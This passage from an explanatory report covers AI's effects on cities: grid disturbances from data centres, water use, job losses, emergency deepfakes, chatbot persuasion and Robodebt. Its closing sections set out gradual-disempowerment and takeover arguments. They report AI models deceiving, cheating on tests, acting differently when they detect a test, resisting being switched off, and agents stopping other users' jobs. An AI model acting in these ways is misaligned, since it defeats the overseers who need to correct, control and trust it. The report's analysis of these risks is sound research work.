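In one second the surplus adds 0.5 gigawatt-seconds, or about 2.2%, to the stored energy. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the generators speed up by about half that percentage, or 1.1%. This raises the frequency from 50 hertz to about 50.54 hertz.

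Ireland's grid is roughly this size. Its operators allow the frequency to change by up to 1 hertz per second, measured over half a second, so the example is within the limit, though it would have exceeded their earlier limit of 0.5 hertz per second. If the frequency changes too fast, generators may disconnect to avoid damage, and enough disconnections could turn the surplus into a shortage.

A continental grid has many more generators. If a 60-hertz grid stored 1,500 gigawatt-seconds of energy, losing 500 megawatts of demand would raise its frequency by only 0.01 hertz per second. It would have to lose about 27 gigawatts at once to match the island's rate. But voltage depends much more on local conditions, so a large grid offers less protection against a sudden rise in voltage than against a rise in frequency.

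### The losses are getting bigger

On 22 July 2026, part of a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia pulled loose, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a joint overheat. PJM reports that data centres cut their draw from the grid by 2,970 megawatts, which pushed up the voltage, and that the high voltage led others to cut another 1,099 megawatts about a minute later. This was a small cascade that spread through rising voltage, as the Iberian blackout did.

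Demand in Dominion's area fell 22%, from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts, according to Dominion's preliminary findings, which PJM published with Wharton's slides. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 allowed under the rules. The data centres returned within half an hour.

The 2026 event was the largest loss of this kind that PJM had seen. PJM puts both the 2024 event and another in February 2025 at about 1,500 megawatts, though NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800 for the later one, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The 2026 event is strong evidence that a single routine fault can remove more than a fifth of an area's demand, but weaker evidence that a blackout is close, because the grid recovered easily. The same loss would be harder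 to absorb when demand is low and fewer generators are running.

The published accounts do not distinguish AI from other computing, and any data centre with similar backup settings could behave the same way. AI training poses its own problem because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, which can make a site's demand swing up and down repeatedly. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", which leave operators little or no time to react.

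### Connection standards

The most direct remedy is a ride-through rule, which requires a data centre to stay connected, or reconnect quickly, when the voltage dips briefly. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said after the July event that data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnecting too early. Wind and solar farms once had a similar problem, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

Some data centres may need to do little more than change their settings, since battery systems can normally return the load to the grid within moments. Sites with diesel-powered flywheel systems usually have to reconnect by hand, so they may find it harder to comply.

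NERC issued an alert in September 2025 and learned from the replies that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger alert, at Level 3. This was the third Level 3 alert in its history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions. For example, grid companies should find out when each data centre will switch to backup power, simulate the effect of a fault, and test new sites by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% where possible. They had to report their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

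On 16 July, six days before the record loss, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal in November. This first set of standards will not include a minimum ride-through requirement, which PJM expects in 2027.

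The proposed standards would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In May, NERC was considering lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. The 50-megawatt threshold would not cover forty neighbouring sites of 40 megawatts each, even though together they could drop 1,600 megawatts of demand, more than in the 2024 event.

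Texas has moved faster. Its grid operator, ERCOT, has adopted ride-through requirements and asks for detailed computer models to check that data centres can meet them, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). The first sites built to the Texas standard are about to open. Alan Cooper, head of the energy company ON.energy, argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (2026) that these sites prove firm rules need not slow construction. How the sites respond to the next few faults nearby will better show whether the standard protects the grid.

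### Can data centres help the grid?

The industry answers fears of a shortage by saying that data centres can use less grid power when it is scarce or generate their own. A grid has to be large enough for its few busiest hours, so even brief reductions can be valuable. A data centre that stopped for 40 hours a year would lose less than 0.5% of its running time. AI training can often pause, but a service that people are using has to keep running or move to another site.

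Regulators are starting to write some of this into the rules. According to headlines in Utility Dive's collection, FERC has approved a service for large users in the central United States that lets the grid operator reduce their supply when the network is short of power, and NERC has credited flexible data centres with improving reliability in some regions. As a last resort, grid operators can also seek federal emergency authority to order large users onto backup generators. An unannounced switch to backup generators disturbed Virginia's grid, but with notice operators can reduce generation to match the drop in demand.

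On-site diesel generators pollute the air around them, and a site that normally runs on its own gas turbines will suddenly need the grid if they fail, unless it shuts down. Cutting demand costs the owner money when it leaves expensive chips idle, so promises to do so are more reliable when they are contractually binding.

### Water and the local votes

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day. The power stations that supplied their electricity consumed about 12 times as much.

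A single data centre can still add substantially to a small town's water demand. The laboratory's figures imply an average of just under 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site running at full power would use about 900 cubic metres a day. That would raise demand by more than a third in the hypothetical town with the AI pump schedule, which uses 2,400 cubic metres a day. The increase could be larger in hot weather, when residents also need more water. Sealed cooling systems evaporate much less water but usually need more electricity, so saving water can add to the strain on the grid.

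On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities banned all data centres. Voters' worries included water, electricity demand and noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports anger over utility costs and pollution.

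The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. According to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026), the proposal would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing, but would not have affected the data centre already under way there. The mayor, who opposed the proposal, cautioned against treating the result as a simple verdict on data centres.

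Counts differ slightly. *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Fortune found 45 measures in the same election. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 46 results that limit data centres and one that favours them from the start of 2026 to 13 November.

A ban can protect a town's water and keep out noise, but it does little about a regional power shortage if the developer builds in the next county on the same grid. A ban could help with sudden disconnections if it spreads data centres out, because a single voltage dip would reach fewer of them. A ban only on sites above 25 megawatts might encourage clusters of smaller ones, which NERC's proposed standards would not cover. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on 15 December on a measure that addresses this by applying its 25-megawatt limit to the combined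 demand of several data centres.

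## How could AI disrupt jobs, information and public services?

AI could eliminate office jobs faster than a city can replace them, spread false reports during an emergency, and repeat one government mistake across thousands of cases. American employers are already hiring fewer young people for the work that AI does best, though economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused. Chatbots have changed people's political opinions in large experiments, but nobody has shown that they decided an election. The worst documented automation failure described here was caused by simple arithmetic, years before today's models existed.

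### How a city loses money when office work disappears

Suppose a city loses 50,000 office jobs that each paid $90,000. Total wages fall by $4.5 billion a year, and a local income tax of 3% brings in $135 million less. If each worker used to commute on 200 days a year, paying $6 in fares and $15 for lunch, the transport system loses $60 million and the cafés lose $150 million. Trains cost almost as much to run half empty as full, so the operator has to cut services, raise fares or ask for more money from the city, whose tax revenue has also fallen.

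These figures assume that nobody finds other work. Most people eventually would, perhaps for lower pay, so the speed of the losses matters as much as their number. Retirements and new businesses might absorb 50,000 lost jobs over ten years without many people noticing, but they could not do so in one year.

Empty offices damage a city more slowly. They lose value and bring in less property tax, so the city has to cut services or raise taxes. That makes it a worse place to live and work, and more people and firms leave. Researchers named this cycle the "doom loop" when remote work emptied offices during the pandemic, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026).

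Axios (2026) reported that Seattle's office values have fallen by about 24% since 2019 and that the city has cut its payroll-tax forecast by more than $50 million over three years. The City of Seattle's *2026 Adopted Budget* reports that the sectors that include many local tech companies lost 47,000 jobs between June 2022 and August 2025, about 2.7% of regional employment. Remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom explain at least part of this, so although Seattle is decent evidence that a city's budget suffers when office work declines, it is poor evidence that AI caused the decline.

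### The missing office jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. This estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

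The size of the gap depends heavily on which past trend is extended. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier put it at about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, so both estimates come from the same organisation. The higher estimate extends the annual growth of 1.9% from 2015 to 2019 and seems to cover a somewhat wider group of industries. Those were five good years, whereas the period from 2005 to 2019 includes a financial crisis.

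The November report counts missing jobs as the shortfall from an assumed growth trend, so the total depends on the growth rate chosen. Thirty million jobs growing at 1.9% a year for seven years become 34.2 million, but at 1.4% they become 33.1 million. That half-point difference amounts to about 1.2 million jobs, most of the shortfall in the report. Its researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may explain part of it.

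The timing also casts some doubt on the AI explanation. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and had fallen 1.9% by February 2026. The models of 2022 could do little office work unaided, so something else must have started the decline. The industries' output kept growing, which could mean that AI made their staff more productive or that firms were shedding people they had never needed.

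### Are young workers losing out to AI?

A more informative test compares workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

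Several findings suggest that AI is contributing to the gap. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025, and it comes mainly from reduced hiring. Employment fell most where people use AI to replace tasks, and it was flat or rising where they use AI to help with them. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology firms, and when they accounted for interest rates or remote work.

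Other evidence weakens the case that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused, which seems right.

The strongest contrary evidence concerns the graduates of 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to compare these graduates' unemployment in June, July and August with earlier summers. It did not rise significantly compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate,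 but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

Both studies could be right. A graduate who hoped to write software but took a job in a shop counts as employed in the survey, but is missing from the payroll records for occupations exposed to AI. If that is common, AI is changing which jobs young people get more than whether they get one. A city would still lose income tax, because the shop probably pays less. The household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so a modest rise in their unemployment might not show up.

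Broader studies find even less disruption. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found that the share of workers in the occupations most at risk stayed stable during the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. A Yale analysis in October 2026 also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But the mix of occupations across the whole workforce is a blunt measure that could easily miss a problem confined to people under 26.

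Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs considers the AI layoffs delayed and expects the current "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year.

A hiring slowdown is hard for a city to detect early. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss. This is a sensible way to detect layoffs, but people who have never had a job generally can't claim. If AI mostly reduces hiring of people entering the workforce, claims could stay low for years while the harm grows.

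### What it could cost New York

The most detailed estimate for a single city is the New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026). The comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, took four national scenarios from Moody's Analytics, added a harsher one and ran all five through the city's own forecasting models. In the baseline, which the office gives a 35% chance, AI raises productivity gradually and does little harm. The table compares the other four scenarios with this baseline.

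| Scenario | Probability | Private-sector jobs compared with the baseline | Tax revenue compared with the baseline, total to fiscal year 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment collapses | 25% | 135,000 fewer in 2027 | $9 billion less |
| AI replaces many routine jobs | 20% | 96,000 fewer in 2030 | $5.5 billion less |
| AI replaces office jobs faster than workers can find new ones | 5% | 259,000 fewer in 2029 | $14 billion less |
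| AI brings a boom | 15% | 28,000 more in 2030 | $8 billion more |

When each loss is multiplied by its probability, the collapse in AI investment contributes about $2.3 billion to New York's expected loss, slightly more than the $1.8 billion from the two job-replacement scenarios combined. New York is exposed to such a collapse because its economy depends partly on Wall Street. The probabilities are judgements, however, and shifting five percentage points from one scenario to another could reverse the order.

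The estimate may also be too low. It covers income, sales and property-transaction taxes, which bring in about half of the city's tax revenue, but leaves out the annual property tax, so a doom loop in office values would add to the loss. Manhattan shows no sign of one yet, and new office leasing there rose 32% in 2025. But entry-level hiring in the city's tech sector has "plummeted", according to the Center for Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC’s Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026).

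New York has about $7.2 billion in its two main reserve funds, roughly half the loss in the worst scenario. The comptroller wants a reserve equal to 16% of tax revenue, or $13.5 billion. That target is based on the city's past recessions, so the case for it does not depend on which AI scenario is right.

### False reports in an emergency

In December 2025, after a small earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England, a picture appeared online showing serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains and sent inspectors, who found the bridge intact. BBC News reported that the picture was apparently AI-generated and that 32 trains ran late.

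Network Rail was right to stop the trains, since ignoring a real collapse would have done far more harm. This is why false content works so well in an emergency: responders have to check it, even if it fools people only briefly. A forger can produce pictures faster than engineers can inspect bridges, so someone who posted fake pictures of 20 collapsed bridges could have tied up every inspection crew in the region.

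Fake videos can also lead people to ignore real ones. Suppose residents see 100 real videos of a flood and 900 AI-generated fakes. A resident who dismisses them all will be right nine times out of ten, but may ignore a real warning and be caught in the flood.

AI-generated videos spread widely when Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025. One showed sharks in a hotel pool and another a wrecked Kingston airport, according to the Associated Press, and the government asked people to rely on official channels. Documented cases of people driving the wrong way or staying at home because of such a video are much harder to find, perhaps because few people did so or because nobody asks survivors whether they had seen one.

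Official channels also make mistakes. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, an evacuation alert meant for one area went to phones across a county of about 10 million people. No AI fake from that disaster is known to have misdirected nearly as many people.

### Can AI change people's minds?

Large experiments show fairly clearly that conversational AI can change people's political views. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved people's agreement with a position by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who were initially opposed. More than a third of the effect of talking to one of the models remained a month later.

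The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear, added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive set-up were wrong.

Chatbots had smaller effects on people's preferences between real candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were closer to 10 points.

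None of this shows that AI has changed an election result. The participants had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, which few voters would give to an opponent's campaign. They also heard only one side, whereas in an election both sides can use chatbots and the effects may cancel out. A 4-point shift on a rating scale is also not the same as 4% of the vote, because most people who move that far still prefer the same candidate.

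*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made much of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. The study predates today's video tools, so it is better evidence about 2024 than about the next election. Reach is now a more important reason for scepticism about the influence of deepfakes, because even a convincing fake has to reach people who didn't already believe its message.

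It may be easier to make people distrust true information than to make them believe false information. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults and found that politicians could win back some support by falsely calling a true scandal misinformation. This tactic worked against written reports but not against video. It is unclear whether people still trust video as much now that anyone can generate it with AI.

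### One faulty rule, thousands of victims

Software that misapplies a rule makes the same mistake in every case it handles, while a caseworker who misunderstands the rule harms only the people assigned to them. Each person harmed by the software sees only their own letter, so they may not realize that others are affected.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest precedent. From 2015 the government used software to find people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

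A person has no work for the first half of the year and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits, then finds a job paying $2,000 a fortnight. They were entitled to every payment, but the software spreads their yearly income of $26,000 evenly, as $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the software calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, which over 13 fortnights becomes a debt of $5,850. The benefit rule here is invented, but Robodebt did average income this way, and people had to find old payslips to disprove their debts.

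In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, or around A$4,000 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. In 2025, it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

The error lasted for years even though anyone with irregular work could have pointed it out. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected the method in individual cases, but the department did not challenge their rulings in a higher court, so it lost those few debts but kept using the method. A royal commission later found that officials had also received legal advice against the scheme. The software made the harm easy to repeat, but people were also responsible because they chose to continue.

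In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. The city kept it online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said he would shut it down to save money.

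Nobody has published a count of the businesses that followed the bad advice, so it is unclear how much harm it caused, if any. The chatbot couldn't fine anyone or stop a payment, which limited the damage. But Robodebt at least applied the same rule to everyone, and a lawyer could test that rule by reading it. A language model can answer one owner correctly and the next one wrongly, depending on how they phrase the question, and no single line of code can be removed to fix this.

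Automated decisions can be easier to correct than human ones. Human caseworkers also make mistakes, but these are scattered across thousands of files, and no audit will find them all. A city that keeps records of its software's decisions can check them together and correct every affected case once it finds the fault. Australia, for example, was eventually able to identify the people it had to repay. This advantage is small unless someone outside the department checks the decisions, and New York's controls on AI were still incomplete when state auditors examined them in 2026.

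### How much of this has already happened?

Mass errors in public services are the best documented of these harms, and a court has counted the victims, but they happened without modern AI. How often today's models will repeat such errors depends on whether governments let them decide cases or only answer questions. Researchers have measured the persuasive ability of current or recent models well, but the effect on real voters is mostly conjecture. The observed harm from fakes in emergencies is limited to train delays and unnecessary inspections.

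The evidence on jobs is stronger than for one of the other two areas and weaker than for the other. Hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI has changed, and AI is plausibly part of the cause. Large losses to city budgets appear only in scenarios. The next year or two of data could change the assessment of jobs more than that of information or public services. The hiring gap has widened steadily for a year, and it will either show up in graduates' unemployment rate or start to look like the result of something other than AI.

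## Could people gradually lose control of the systems they depend on?

Within a few years, a city could lose the ability to run a service without AI, even if nobody decided that it should. It is much less certain that a whole society could lose control this way, because people would still vote, own property and choose what to hand over. Nobody has yet measured such a loss. The researchers who fear it and their critics disagree mainly about how much control those powers would give people once AI did nearly all the work.

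### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most early accounts of AI catastrophe involved a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower danger. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, although no AI system has to seize power. The argument has four main premises:

- Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, and one that relies on human soldiers and officials can't easily give orders they would all refuse.
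- AI removes this need as it takes over work and decisions.
- Competition rewards the companies and states that hand over more.
- Losses in one area cause losses in others. People with less money have less say in politics, and a government that needs them less may let their incomes fall further.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing both their influence over important decisions and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition. A society that let AI write its budgets would still be in control if voters could end the arrangement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, similarly treats an individual's deference to AI as harmful only when it distorts their view of reality or leads to judgements that aren't really their own.

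### Do institutions need people's work?

Pensioners are a counterexample to the first premise. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy even though decades of large oil revenues have made its government less dependent on taxing wages. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so existing institutions may survive a change in where the government's money comes from.

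But a vote matters only if officials, courts and police carry out the result. Today people do those jobs, and many of them would refuse to help a government that ignored an election. If AI did those jobs instead, whether the result was carried out would depend on whose instructions the AI followed.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems worked as intended. Kulveit replied under the essay that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say in them. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example supports Kulveit's claim that formal power can become empty, but it also suggests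 that powerful people notice what they are losing and fight to keep it.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions serve people well even now. If they don't, the gradual disempowerment argument starts from too optimistic an assumption, and dependence on AI could develop sooner.

### Would ownership protect people?

Davidson's main economic objection is that people would still own capital. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but the income would go to these human owners. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves.

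This protects owners much better than it protects everyone else. Suppose wages make up 60% of a city's income, and the poorer half of its residents earn a third of the wages and own 3% of the capital. They now receive about 21% of the city's income. Without wages they would receive 3%, unless the government taxed the owners and shared out the money. Davidson accepts that economic power would become far more concentrated. He thinks a few people taking all the power, or badly behaved AI causing a catastrophe, is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI. For residents living on 3% of the city's income, it may not matter much whether a few owners are in charge or nobody is.

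Kulveit answered that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A defender of the paper added that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, which would no longer be possible. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* cites the British aristocracy as a precedent. It controlled the political system when the industrial revolution began but lost its relative power, partly because the valuable kind of capital changed. However, the aristocrats lost out to other people and many stayed rich, so the precedent is good evidence that owners can fall behind but weak evidence that they would end up with nothing.

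### Competition, culture and choice

Competition can shift power to AI even if nobody changes their mind about checking its decisions. Suppose half of an industry has people check every important AI decision, and the other half skips the checks and grows 5% a year faster. After 20 years, the careful firms' share has fallen to about 27%. A law requiring every firm to make the same checks would remove the advantage, except for competitors abroad. The example fits a city waterworks less well because its customers can't go elsewhere, so the pressure to skip checks comes from its budget instead.

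*Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Handing work to AI might therefore increase a person's influence at first, which would make a later loss harder to foresee.

AI may come to produce most of what people read and watch. Davidson expects people to keep control as consumers, because they choose what to pay for. Kulveit responded that culture shapes what people want. One commenter doubted that the larger producer would necessarily win, because AI makes content so cheap that groups with 1% of the funding might make equally engaging material. That seems plausible for entertainment, but it is less reassuring if a few companies decide which material people see.

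Taken alone, the claim that losses reinforce each other is the weakest of the four premises. One of Kulveit's co-authors complained that Davidson had ignored it, and argued that the feedback between economy and culture could easily work against people. Davidson replied that he couldn't see why an economy, culture and state that serve people now wouldn't keep each other doing so. Both have a point, because feedback amplifies a change without determining its direction. The argument therefore needs one of the other premises to explain why a change against people would begin.

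People also choose what to delegate to AI, and so far they have mostly kept a supervising role. In an MIT study of more than 20 companies, cited in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), employees moved into such roles. This is some evidence that people remain in control, although supervisors can stop checking the AI's work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that through many small decisions to delegate, people can lose the skill, confidence and judgement to manage without AI.

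AI could also improve human judgement. Davidson argues that truthful AI advisers could warn leaders of what they were about to lose, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-behaved AI might be a grave mistake, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. A reply pointed out that leaders already choose bad advisers when better ones are available.

It also matters whom a government's AI serves. Kulveit thinks that if it served the state as an institution, officials would come to rubber-stamp its decisions, and if it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. They might, but only if they could agree on new goals and still had the means to impose them.

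### One catastrophe or many smaller harms?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or permanent collapse. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by an AI far more capable than people. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it might once have survived.

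Her example of the accumulative route is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has ruined public debate, and criminals have taken over household devices. An AI-driven cyber attack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, infrastructure can keep working even though people are no longer in charge.

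The cascade formula 1/(1 − m), where m is the average number of further failures that each failure causes, shows how small harms could compound. Suppose each harm raises m by 0.02. The first raises it from 0.50 to 0.52 and adds 0.08 to the expected number of failures. The twentieth raises it from 0.88 to 0.90 and adds 1.67, or 20 times as much. A regulator that assessed each harm separately, as though m were still 0.50, would estimate that each adds only 0.08 and would approve all 20.

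The decisive route would become more credible if AI systems showed lasting aims that their developers had not intended, or acquired money and computing power without permission. The accumulative route would become more credible if shocks of similar size did more damage each decade and took longer to recover from, and investigators could trace part of the change to AI. For example, Spain restored its power 16 hours after the 2025 blackout. It would be a warning sign if restoring power after a similar blackout in 2035 took a week because engineers could no longer work without AI. The accumulative route is easier to test for early, since society should weaken measurably before it collapses, whereas a decisive catastrophe might follow years of calm.

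One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread worldwide, but societies recovered from it, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both scenarios for showing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who describes citizens resisting surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. But the broader criticism is sound. American voters restricted data centres in nearly every local ballot in November 2026, so people can still stop an AI project, even if they were thinking more about bills and water than about losing influence.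 Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", so he doesn't conclude that resistance makes society safe.

### An AI system with aims of its own

A more direct concern is that an AI system could pursue goals nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. Kasirzadeh describes the two ideas behind the classic argument. First, high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not share people's goals. Second, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so systems with very different goals might all resist being turned off.

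Dependence on an AI system would make it more dangerous. If it ran a city's grid and turning it off meant a blackout, the operators would hesitate even after they had found a fault. A system could become this hard to turn off without threatening anyone, simply by being useful for years.

Current evidence shows some of the relevant behaviour but not the whole pattern. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the expert review of the same name, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their own situation in leading models. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* also reports that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently, so good test results are less reassuring than they look. But a model can cheat because its training rewarded high scores, without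 having any aim that lasts beyond the task. The agents that stopped other users' jobs in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments may just have been pursuing their own tasks too narrowly.

Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. Some call it implausible, according to the security professionals' association ASIS, while others consider it likely enough to take seriously.

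Gradual disempowerment overlaps with the more direct danger of AI that seeks power. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He doubts that this condition would last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on fixing the misalignment. Those systems would either be good enough to help fix it or bad enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the more direct danger. Kulveit disagrees that the argument depends on misalignment in the ordinary sense. He thinks people could lose influence even if AI did what its developers wanted and handled conflicts between their wishes reasonably well.

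### When can a city no longer switch an AI system off?

Davidson also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) want to prepare now. Waiting is reasonable only if it doesn't make the problem much harder to reverse, and a waterworks is a good example for checking whether it would.

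A city with 60 pumping stations might need at least 50 of them to keep up the water pressure. If one worker can run five stations by hand, ten workers have to be on duty at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take 42 people working 40 hours each. In an emergency, 20 people working 12 hours a day could manage for a week or two.

The city has 70 trained workers when it puts AI in charge. Each year 10% of them leave, and nobody trains their replacements to work by hand. In the fifth year the number falls below 42, and the city can no longer do without the AI for long. It would still have enough trained workers to manage for a short period until the twelfth year, when the number falls below 20. But the city also removes the hand controls from two stations a year as it modernises them. In the sixth year fewer than 50 stations still have them, so the city can no longer operate manually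 even for a short period, though the AI may have worked perfectly throughout.

The old automatic controllers would postpone that moment, because they could run the pumps without AI or a large staff, but only if the city has kept and tested them.

Suppose a city's manual fallback costs $1 million a year to maintain, but would take $30 million and three years to rebuild. Neglecting it for six years saves $6 million, which is worth it financially only if the chance of needing to rebuild is below one in five. This calculation leaves out the worst part, which is that during the three-year rebuild the city would have to keep relying on an AI system it no longer trusted.

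Contracts can make a city lose control of its systems sooner. The city may owe a large fee for leaving early, or find that the supplier owns the pump settings and operating records it needs to change systems. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* observes that a public body can demand conditions far more easily before it builds an AI system into its work than afterwards. Pendleton and colleagues warn that fixing problems could become prohibitively expensive once AI is part of critical infrastructure. A right to change suppliers would let the city leave one company, but the city would still need AI.

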